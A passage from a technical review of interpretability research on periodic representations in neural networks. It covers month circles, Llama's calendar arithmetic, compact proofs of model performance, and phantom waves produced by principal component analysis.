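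The missing information comes from other words. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite, so the seasonal words around a month indicate its position in the year. When the researchers kept only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, again without any scores between months, the circle reappeared. It did not reappear when they replaced the seasonal words with the number words "one" to "seventeen".

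The edit matters so little because it changes only 12 × 12 = 144 entries, while the eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow in proportion to the number of words that vary with the seasons. An embedding with fewer dimensions than words must keep the largest patterns and lose some individual entries, so it restores the circle.

### Years, Lissajous curves and Chebyshev polynomials

Years don't wrap around, so 2020 is not next to 1700. The eigenvectors of their table are still waves, but the ends of the range change which frequencies fit. Let x run from −1 for the first year to 1 for the last, and let the scores fall off as e^(−d/σ), where d is the distance between two years on this scale. The coordinates of the embedding are then, up to scaling and a constant,

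sin(k₁x), cos(k₂x), sin(k₃x), cos(k₄x), …,

with frequencies that satisfy tan k = −σk for the sines and tan k = k/(1 + σ(1 + σ)k²) for the cosines. They are generally not whole multiples of one another.

Plotting any two of these coordinates against each other gives a Lissajous curve, the path of a point that oscillates horizontally at one frequency and vertically at another. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted curves in Wikipedia embeddings of the years. The curves have kinks at the two world wars, which so many articles discuss that those years don't fit the pattern of the other years. The 365 calendar dates trace closed Lissajous curves.

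The waves also explain why a linear probe can recover the year from an embedding in which no coordinate varies linearly with the year. A weighted sum of sines can approximate a line, and each additional frequency improves the approximation. A successful probe is therefore no evidence that the model represents years along a straight line.

The formula for the frequencies implies a connection to Chebyshev polynomials. When σ is large, meaning that the scores fall off slowly compared with the range of years, the frequencies approach π/2, π, 3π/2 and so on. If we write s for the first coordinate, sin(πx/2), the next two are

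cos(πx) = 1 − 2s² = −T_2(s),
sin(3πx/2) = 3s − 4s³ = −T_3(s).

Apart from sign and scale, the nth coordinate is thus the Chebyshev polynomial T_n of the first. This works because an open range has only one wave at each frequency, whereas a circle has both a cosine and a sine, and the sines can't be written as polynomials in the first cosine.

An exact match requires the second frequency to be twice the first, but the ratio depends on σ and is only 1.62 when σ = 1 and 1.87 when σ = 5. Even an exact match would not mean that a network had learned Chebyshev polynomials, since both coordinates come directly from the statistics.

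### Chords and the night sky

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) proves a general result that covers calendar shifts and other symmetries. If the operations of a group rearrange a set of words without changing their scores, the coordinates of the words' embeddings are entries of the group's irreducible representations. For the months, these entries are the Fourier modes. In a small Wikipedia corpus of 17 million words, neighbouring months were typically 31 degrees apart in the plane of the first harmonic and 66 degrees in the plane of the second, close to the expected 30 and 60.

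The musical example is the 24 major and minor triads, the basic three-note chords. Transposition moves every note of a chord up by the same number of semitones. Inversion turns the chord upside down, which exchanges major and minor. Transpositions and inversions together form a group of 24 operations, exactly one of which takes any given chord to any other. The order of the operations matters, so the group has irreducible representations with 2 × 2 matrices, like those for permutations.

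Storan and colleagues counted which chords occur close together in 371 Bach chorales. They replaced each group of scores that should be equal under transposition and inversion with the group's average. The averaged table explained 82.2% of the variance in the original scores, and none of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords came near that. Transposition alone explained 83.0%, using 26 free parameters instead of 19. Adding inversion therefore lowers the explained variance by only 0.8 percentage points, although transposition alone already accounts for most of the regularity.

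The strongest pattern in the resulting embeddings is a pair of interleaved circles, one for major chords and one for minor chords. Both have frequency 5 over the twelve semitones, so moving up one semitone means turning 150 degrees. A fifth is seven semitones, or 1,050 degrees, 30 degrees short of three full turns, so chords a fifth apart, such as C and G, are neighbours on the circle. This order is the circle of fifths, which earlier researchers had found in embeddings trained on about 89,000 popular songs.

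Predicted and actual chord positions agreed with an average cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction. The two sets of positions were not fully independent, because the researchers calculated the embeddings from the same table of scores that supplied the free numbers for the prediction. The theorem also guarantees the pattern once the table is nearly symmetric. ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on chord sequences, is a better test of whether networks learn the pattern. In the layer where the pattern was strongest, agreement was 0.91, with the free numbers taken from the model's own activations.

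For stars, the symmetry is rotation of the celestial sphere, and the waves are spherical harmonics. The three harmonics of degree 1 are the coordinates of a point on the sphere. There are five of degree 2, seven of degree 3 and so on, with finer ripples at each degree. Berdnikov and Liokumovich had found that language models place 188 stars and constellations on a sphere when the prompt is about closeness in the sky. If that sphere comes from word statistics, the models' representations should contain higher harmonics too.

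Storan and colleagues found them in the published activations of Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters. Its first four directions of variation mostly captured degree-1 patterns, along with a distinction between stars and constellations. The next four were mostly of degree 2, followed by degree 3. Five of the seven models had this ordering. The degree-1 pattern matched the true positions in the sky with a similarity of 0.92, compared with 0.12 when the researchers shuffled the objects. For the degree-2 pattern, the similarities were 0.73 and 0.17.

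They also looked for the sphere in text. Of 24 astronomy books, they kept the four in which objects close together in the sky also tended to appear close together on the page. These four star guides total only 131,000 words. Embeddings calculated from them matched the sky with a similarity of 0.55, against 0.22 for shuffled objects, but the degree-2 pattern was barely above the range expected by chance. Because the researchers selected the books using related statistics, the result shows that such text can produce a sphere but doesn't establish that astronomy books generally do. In a simulation based on the star guides, 32 to 64 times as much text was enough to match the model's precision.

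### Between Monday and Tuesday

These theories explain where words lie on a circle or sphere, but not whether the space between two words represents anything in a model. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this for weekdays, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B, by drawing a smooth closed curve through the average activations of the seven days.

They first moved an activation around this curve at a constant speed in layer 2. The model's output changed in steps, staying almost the same near each weekday and changing quickly in between. When they did the same in layer 28, near the end of the model, the output changed more smoothly. This explains why Wurgaft and colleagues, who had steered in a late layer, saw gradual changes from one day to the next.

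The model was also least sensitive to small disturbances near the seven days. These seven regions of low sensitivity extend inwards and outwards from the curve like the spokes of a wheel. Earlier research suggests that models are less sensitive around activations that ordinary text produces. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that this is not firmly established, and that part of the pattern comes from the seven weekday names among the possible next words.

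Gupta and colleagues tested whether positions between the days on the weekday circle represent the time of day. They found that the model does represent the time of day, but not on that circle. Engels and colleagues had found that early hours move a weekday towards the previous day and late hours towards the next. Gupta and colleagues saw the same shifts, but they were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. In prompts that ask for an hour, such as the beginning of a sentence about when a train leaves on Wednesday, moving the weekday halfway towards its neighbour changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move in a direction off the circle that separates early from late times changed it by one to two hours.

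Prompts that expressed uncertainty between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", didn't fill the gaps between spokes either. Activations stayed near one of the two days' spokes and moved towards the centre as the choice became more even. In ordinary web text, the points for each weekday looked widely scattered. Most of the scatter came from the preceding words, which shift all seven days together. Once the researchers subtracted this shared shift, the points formed seven separate clusters.

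Weekdays may be an especially favourable case for this result, since there are no words for values between them.

### Six months after August

Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by converting August to 8, adding 6 to get 14, and only later converting 14 to February. Small networks that add on a clock instead rotate around a circle, which here would mean starting at August and turning halfway round the circle of months.

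The model's mistakes already suggest this. No starting point on a circle is special, so passing December should make no difference. On questions covering every month and offsets of up to 24, the model was always right when the month's number plus the offset was at most 12, but only 55% of the time when the sum was larger. The contrast was almost the same for hours (100% and 61%) and weaker for weekdays (95% and 65%).

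To find where the calculation happens, they looked at the last word of the prompt for directions that carry the starting month, the offset or the answer, using the same swapping procedure as for ordinary addition. If the values along the starting-month directions are copied from "six months after October" into "two months after April", the model should answer December, two months after October. The table shows how often swaps in layer 18 had the predicted effect. The first two columns are for swaps just before that layer's neurons, and the last is for swaps just after them.

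| Task | Starting value | Offset | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Ordinary addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

After the neurons, the success rate for the starting month falls by about 80 percentage points. The neurons of layer 18 therefore appear to combine the two inputs into an answer. (In ordinary addition, the two numbers are harder to separate from each other even before this step.)

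A probe can find the circle of months at the word "August" throughout the model, but at the last word, where the model computes the answer, no circle for the answer reliably appears until layers 22 to 25.

Feucht and colleagues tested what layer 18 produces by swapping answer directions between different kinds of question. When they copied the directions from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February, which is month 14 if you keep counting past December. Across months, weekdays and hours, swaps in this layer gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time. For months, they did so about as often as the model answers correctly without intervention.

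The reverse swap, from a question about months into an addition, made the model give the expected sum in more than 60% of cases and never a month. Sums of 3 and 15 both correspond to March, but the swap led to different numbers, so the model had not yet subtracted 12 from the larger sum. Even for questions that the model answered wrongly, the swap produced the correct sum 63% of the time. For example, the model fails to name June when asked for twenty months after October, but the swap often produces the correct sum of 30. Many errors therefore arise when the model converts a correct sum to a month.

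In these swaps, the model sometimes answered 114 instead of 14. The researchers suggest that questions about months never need a hundreds digit, so the activations leave it undetermined.

The sum has the base-10 waves found in ordinary addition, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and no wave of period 12. Feucht and colleagues trained probes for these waves on addition alone, then used them to change answers about the calendar. For "four months after March", setting the waves to represent 6 instead of 7 should change July to June. On average this worked for months, weekdays and hours, which is good evidence that these tasks and addition share a mechanism.

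The evidence is also weakest here. As with ordinary addition, the researchers had to enlarge the waves tenfold, and even then the method largely failed on some questions, such as "three months after January".

The 28 neurons that do much of the ordinary addition in layer 18 also matter for the calendar. For offsets of up to one full cycle, accuracy changed as follows:

| Task | Original model | Without the 28 neurons | Without the layer's other neurons |
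|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% |

Reversing the sign of the 28 neurons' activity lowered accuracy even more, to between 15% and 20%. But accuracy without these neurons was well above chance (8% for months) in every case, so other parts of the model must also contribute.

These neurons also suggest how Llama multiplies waves, a step that earlier work on GPT-J could not isolate. Each neuron in Llama multiplies two factors, which are weighted sums of its inputs, after passing one of them through an activation function. For questions about hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons have one factor that depends mostly on the starting value and another that depends mostly on the offset. In one of these neurons, the first factor responds to hours divisible by 5 and the second to offsets that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 5.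 In ordinary addition, both factors of every neuron depend on both numbers, so the mechanism is less clear.

Weekdays fit the account less neatly, because it is unclear which number the model assigns to each day. The swaps worked best with Monday as 5, but the steering worked best with Saturday as 0. The researchers say they don't understand the numbering. They also studied only one model and only questions that count forwards, and did not work out how the model converts 14 to February.

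### Was the circle causal after all?

Engels and colleagues had described their circles as the first known to be causal in a language model, based on interventions in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The results from Llama 3.1 don't necessarily contradict those interventions. If an intervention moves August to October on the circle of months, the model should give a later answer whether it adds by rotating further around the circle or by first converting October to 10. The intervention can therefore show that the model reads the month from the circle, but not that it adds by rotation.

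The newer results do count against the rotation algorithm, at least in Llama 3.1 8B. A model that rotated a circle of twelve months would not distinguish 3 from 15 or do worse when the sum passed December, and its answer would presumably lie on that circle as soon as it was computed. Feucht and colleagues did not test Mistral 7B, so that model might add differently. The circle might also help Llama convert the sum to a month, its last step, since the circle appears in the later layers, where this conversion happens.

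### Training a model towards the ideal circles

If a model adds using base-10 waves, making those waves cleaner might improve its answers. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tried this with Llama 3.1 8B and the months in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*. They used longer offsets than before, with sums of up to 96, and the original model answered only 36.3% of these questions correctly.

They trained a small set of additional weights in an early layer without scoring the model's answers. The training objective instead used the waves of periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 for the starting month and the offset in layer 18. Its first term reduced the distance between each value's average position and its ideal position on an evenly spaced circle. A second term controlled how widely individual questions scattered around that average. The training questions had sums of up to 24.

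Accuracy on the full set rose to 73.3%, compared with 71.9% after ordinary fine-tuning on the correct answers to the same training questions. Ordinary fine-tuning also sharpened the base-10 waves for the sum and left waves of other periods almost unchanged, although its objective did not involve waves.

A further test suggests that the sharper circles explain little of the model's gain in accuracy. Todd and colleagues copied the sharpened circles from the trained model into the original one, leaving everything else as it was. Accuracy rose only from 36.3% to 37.3%, no more than when they copied a random set of directions. Copying the 16 directions in which the two models differed most recovered most of the improvement. The training must therefore have changed other activations along with the circles, and those other changes caused most of the improvement.

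The result was similar on a second task, in which the model had to continue text with a fixed line width and break each line in the right place. Llama represents the number of characters since the last line break on a helix, and removing the helix's three main directions made its line breaks much worse. Training towards an ideal helix reduced the average error from 13.5 characters to 7.3, while ordinary fine-tuning reduced it to 4.6. Ordinary fine-tuning gave the more accurate model even though the ideal helix explained only 73% of the variance in its relevant activations, compared with 93% after training towards the helix.

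## Tests that a learned basis explains behaviour

Copying cleaner circles into Llama's activations barely improved its answers, so a close fit between waves and a model's activations is a poor guide to how much of its behaviour the waves explain. The same problem arises with any basis, a set of patterns (such as Fourier modes or irreducible representations) that researchers add together to describe a network. Evidence for a basis ranges from a sparse spectrum, which is easy to obtain, to a proof about the network's accuracy, which is much harder.

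### From a sparse spectrum to a proof

A sparse spectrum is the weakest evidence that a learned basis explains behaviour. If a few frequencies contain most of the power in an embedding, periodic structure is present, but the network may be unable to use it. When Fu and colleagues replaced the numbers in a transformer's training text at random, its spectrum kept its spikes, but probes could no longer decode the remainders. A dense spectrum can also hide periodic structure, as it did for multiplication until researchers reordered the numbers by exponent.

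A good fit to neurons supports a stronger conclusion, because neurons compute intermediate results. But it describes each neuron separately, so it doesn't show whether the neurons together account for all of the network's behaviour. In Wu and colleagues' 100 permutation networks, the neurons always matched the proposed account, but for about half of the networks, a proof based on that account could not guarantee any accuracy.

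If a probe works on new inputs, the information is available to later layers in a simple form, but those layers may not use it, or may use it for something else. For example, a probe can read a circular representation of months from Llama 3.1 8B, but the model adds months as ordinary numbers.

Ablation is the first test that changes the network. If accuracy drops sharply when a few frequencies are removed but not when the others are, the network depends on those few. Ablation doesn't show how the network produces them, because a memorised addition table would fail in the same way.

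Researchers can intervene by setting the waves to represent a different value and predicting the network's new answer. A correct prediction is less likely to happen by luck than a drop in accuracy, because any wrong answer lowers accuracy but only one answer matches the prediction. However, two algorithms can predict the same change, as rotation and ordinary addition do when researchers move a month around its circle.

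A proof covers every input and bounds how much the unexplained parts of the network could lower its accuracy. But a high guaranteed accuracy is evidence for an explanation only if the proof uses that explanation, since testing every input would also prove the accuracy. When a proof fails, the problem may be the proof rather than the explanation, as may have been the case with Wu and colleagues' coset proof.

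### How an explanation becomes a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) developed this test in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, on a task with no periodic structure. They trained 151 transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP neurons, to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. The networks averaged 99.92% accuracy. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number just below it, so 20 gets nearly 20,000 times the weight of 12. It then copies whatever it attends to.

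A proof can use the explanation to avoid testing all 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs. For example, attention outputs a weighted average of the values it receives, so if the network is right on all the simpler inputs that combine the largest number, the last number and at most one of the others, it must also be right on the full input. Other shortcuts rely on attention depending mainly on a number's size.

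| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Test every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Test inputs with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Avoid testing combinations of three numbers | 70.2% | 2 million |
| Also simplify the attention and direct-path calculations | 28.3% | 2 million |

Gross and colleagues compare such a proof to a worst-case ablation. An ordinary ablation replaces the unexplained part of a network with zeros or averages, while the proof uses the values that would most reduce the network's performance.

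Small errors can greatly weaken a proof's guarantee. A hundred errors of 0.01 with random signs typically add up to about 0.1, but a proof that can't rule out that they all have the same sign must allow for a total of 1. Simplifying three of the network's matrices separately gave a worst-case error orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless.

The proofs also guaranteed higher accuracy for networks that followed the explanation more closely, even when the proofs were the same length. The guaranteed accuracy can therefore serve as a grade for the explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method because it measures accuracy and simplicity together.

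### Bounding the neurons that add

Yip and colleagues applied this approach to the ReLU neurons of their modulus-59 transformer. In their account, the neurons of each frequency approximate an integral by a sum of rectangles. Their proof limits the error of that approximation:

1. Split ReLU(x) into x/2 and |x|/2. The first part adds a term from a to a term from b, so it is cheap to calculate exactly.
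2. For the second part, the ideal output is proportional to the integral of h(φ) = |cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)| · cos(wc + 2φ). Each neuron contributes one rectangle, whose height is the value of h at the neuron's phase φ_i.
3. The slope of h is never steeper than 2, whatever a, b and c are. At a distance d from φ_i, the curve is therefore at most 2d above or below the top of the rectangle.
4. Add up these largest possible differences. The total error is at most 2 Σ ∫ |φ − φ_i| dφ, where each integral covers the width of one rectangle.
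5. Add an allowance for output phases that are not exactly twice the input phases.

The limit on the slope holds for all inputs, so a single pass over the neurons covers all 59² = 3,481 pairs and every candidate answer. This pass takes time at most proportional to the number of weights, while running the network on every pair would take that long for each pair.

The table gives the errors as fractions of the integral's average size. A bound of 1 or more would be worthless, because a layer that always output zero would do as well.

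| Frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual error, from trying all inputs | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Proved bound | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

The bounds are valid but roughly 10 to 16 times as large as the real errors, partly because the phases are unevenly spaced. The phases at frequency 12 are 0.054 radians apart on average. If they were evenly spaced and each rectangle were centred on its phase, step 4 would give a bound of only about 0.20. The proof also adds up all the errors, although a region with too much rectangle area often lies next to one with too little, and the two partly cancel. Yip and colleagues do not know how to calculate this cancellation with little computation.

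Unlike Wu and colleagues' proofs for permutations, these bounds cover only the neurons' output and do not guarantee any particular accuracy, although the network answers every pair correctly. The sum in the proof also includes only each neuron's main wave, not the weaker wave at twice that frequency. The proof therefore supports the account of how neurons double the angle but does not cover the complete network.

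### Finding a basis without guessing it

All these tests require someone to propose a basis first. Fourier modes were a natural guess for modular addition, but most tasks have no equally natural candidate. Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, tried to obtain the basis from the trained network instead.

The empirical neural tangent kernel measures how strongly a small training step on one input would change the network's output on another. To calculate it for the inputs x and x′, find how much the output at x would change with a small change in each weight, do the same at x′, multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products:

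K(x, x′) = Σ (∂f(x)/∂W) · (∂f(x′)/∂W).

The values for all pairs of inputs form a table. Each eigenvector of this table assigns a number to every input, as a Fourier mode does. Lin hypothesises that the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues correspond to the features the network has learned.

The first test used an MLP with 512 squaring neurons and a modulus of 29, which has 14 frequencies. The eigenvalues dropped sharply after the first 56 and again after the next 56. The first 56 eigenvectors matched the waves in a and in b with a score of 27.5, where 28 is perfect. The next 56 matched the waves in a + b and a − b with a score of 26.5. Random directions scored about 1.8.

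The first of these matches exists before training, so it is not evidence of learning. With one-hot inputs, the first layer's contribution to the kernel is zero for two pairs that share neither number, and before training it is about equally large for all pairs that share one. Shifting all the numbers leaves this pattern unchanged, so its eigenvectors are Fourier modes. The match with waves in a + b, however, started small and grew during training, fastest at about the time the network began to generalise.

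The result for a one-layer transformer is more convincing, because that network used only two of the 14 frequencies, 1 and 12, and symmetry alone does not distinguish those two from the rest. Lin calculated a separate kernel for each layer's weights. At the output layer, the top five eigenvectors matched the waves in a + b at these two frequencies with a score of 3.97 out of 4. In earlier layers, the top five matched the waves in a and b with scores of about 3.9.

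Lin also applied the method to Gemma-3-270M, a small language model, using 1,024 passages from simple children's stories. For 13 of 14 grammatical features, such as whether the next word is a noun, the best eigenvector identified the feature better than the best principal component, a standard baseline. The differences were mostly modest. For nouns, the eigenvector ranked a passage with the feature above one without it 99.4% of the time, compared with 96.4% for the principal component.

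Lin describes the evidence as correlational, since none of the experiments changed a network along these eigenvectors to see the effect. The scores compare whole groups of eigenvectors, so a single eigenvector may still mix several waves. Lin recognised the waves by comparing the eigenvectors with a known solution, so on a task without one, someone would have to work out what the eigenvectors mean.

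### Sine waves from principal component analysis

Principal component analysis finds the direction in which a set of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Researchers often use it to plot circles and helices in networks, but it can produce sine waves from data that have no periodic structure.

The clearest case is a random walk, in which a point repeatedly takes an independent random step. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved what happens when the number of dimensions is much larger than the number of steps, n. Over time t, the position along component k is, apart from scale,

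cos(πkt/n),

and for long walks the component's share of the variance is 6/(π²k²). The first component gets 61%, the second 15% and the third 7%. In a simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, plots of one component against another closely matched the predicted Lissajous curves.

The reason is similar to the one for the circle of seasons. The average squared distance between two positions in the walk depends only on the number of steps between them. Shifting the whole walk in time therefore barely changes the table of similarities, except near the two ends, and the eigenvectors of such a table are waves.

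Like the waves for years, these also have Chebyshev form, because cos(πkt/n) is T_k of cos(πt/n).

Real data can produce the same effect if they change smoothly or contain copies of one signal shifted in time. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, discuss Shinn's demonstration of these "phantom oscillations" in the kinds of signals that neuroscientists record. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives a simple example in which every neuron produces the same bump of activity z(t), but with a small delay or advance τ. Each neuron's signal is then approximately

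z(t) + τz′(t) + ½τ²z″(t).

The principal components resemble the bump, its slope and its curvature, which have one, two and three humps, much like waves of increasing frequency. The problem also occurs in genetics, where neighbouring populations tend to be genetically similar. This similarity alone creates periodic patterns on maps of the components, which can obscure traces of real migrations. Frichot, Schoville and colleagues (2012) developed a version of the analysis that corrects for this effect in *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation*.

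*From Neurons to Neutrons* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) says that in phantom waves, each component typically has its own frequency, and lower frequencies explain more of the variance. Word embeddings of years and months largely fit this description, and the smooth word statistics that Karkada and colleagues measured are enough to explain the waves in these embeddings.

Networks trained on modular addition don't fit the signature of smoothness, because one-hot inputs have no neighbours over which to vary smoothly and key frequencies such as 35 and 52 are not the lowest available. McCracken and colleagues placed Fourier transforms beside component plots of such networks. In one network, the first two components both had frequency 35 and formed a circle, while the third had frequency 8, so plotting it against the first gave a Lissajous curve. The number embeddings of language models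 don't fit the signature either, because smoothness would produce a steady decline in power towards higher frequencies, not separate spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10.

### A control for smoothness

Component analysis can produce waves from smooth data alone, so a control has to keep the data's smoothness and remove any other structure. Researchers can measure how the similarity between the network's vectors for two inputs falls with the distance between the inputs, then generate many sets of random vectors with the same fall-off. They apply the same component analysis to each set and record the frequency of each wave and its share of the variance. A wave in the network is evidence of extra periodic structure only if it is stronger than the waves in nearly all the random sets.

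Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared the path of a network's weights during training with a random walk. For ResNet-50, an image classifier, the principal components' shares of the variance resembled those of a random walk with a steady drift.

Shuffling the order of the inputs is a weaker control because it destroys smoothness along with any periodicity, so smooth data without a period will also differ from the shuffled version. Testing whether new points fall on a fitted curve has the same weakness. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a wave of period 100 to GPT-J's representations of numbers, leaving out numbers ending in 3, and found that the omitted numbers fell roughly where the fit predicted. This suggests that the representations lie on a continuous curve, but a smooth curve without a period could give the same result.

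*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) warns that turning points in such plots may be artefacts. It accepts one trend only because that trend agrees with changes in the loss on unfamiliar inputs.

Kitouni and colleagues tested networks that predict properties of atomic nuclei, such as binding energy, from the numbers of protons and neutrons. The embeddings of these numbers form a helix. Keeping only the strongest components preserved most of the networks' performance, but this is weak evidence, because the strongest components of smooth data would also contain most of the information. A split between even and odd numbers is better evidence, because it corresponds to the fastest possible wave over whole numbers, which smoothness would make one of the weakest. Altering the helix also showed that its shape affects the output. Stretching it shifted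 the predictions by a constant amount, and widening it sharpened their downward arcs.

A network's representation may also contain waves because it has few dimensions. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) considers points around a circle whose vectors should be similar to those of their neighbours and at right angles to all the others. This is possible with enough dimensions, but in five dimensions the best approximation makes the similarity rise and fall repeatedly with distance. These waves are a real property of the representation, but they come from packing many vectors into a small space and need not reflect a periodic task.

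### How far small networks are a guide to large ones

Neel Nanda, who led the analysis of the modulus-113 transformer, later reviewed the post that first presented it, *A mechanistic interpretability analysis of grokking*. Nanda is proud of the work but writes, "I think people often overrate it". Nanda thinks its main value is proving that people can recover an unexpected algorithm from a trained network, which is the aim of mechanistic interpretability, and finds the algorithm itself and the insights into grokking much less interesting. The network was also unusually easy to study because it was small and trained on a clean task, and some of its details remained unexplained.

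One commenter on the post called the work some of the most significant research in years on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as intended. Nanda replied that it did not belong in that category.

Nanda thought the specific techniques were too closely tied to Fourier modes and modular addition to be much use on real models, but hoped they would be relevant to how language models add. He was partly right, since GPT-J and Llama do use waves to add. However, rotation did not carry over to Llama's calendar questions, where it had seemed most natural.

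Kitouni and colleagues are more optimistic, because methods from work on modular addition helped them find recognisable physics in networks trained on real nuclear data. But those networks were small, and the researchers could compare their findings with decades of nuclear theory.

The work on proofs gives more reason for caution. Yip and colleagues note that earlier researchers treated the neurons of modular-addition networks as a black box, even though many considered these networks well understood. Gross and colleagues expect unexplained errors to be a problem in larger models too, because there may be no short explanation of why they don't build up from layer to layer. They suggest that guarantees about typical errors may have to replace worst-case guarantees. By 2025, Nanda, who now runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, had moved away from the hope of fully reverse-engineering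 AI models.
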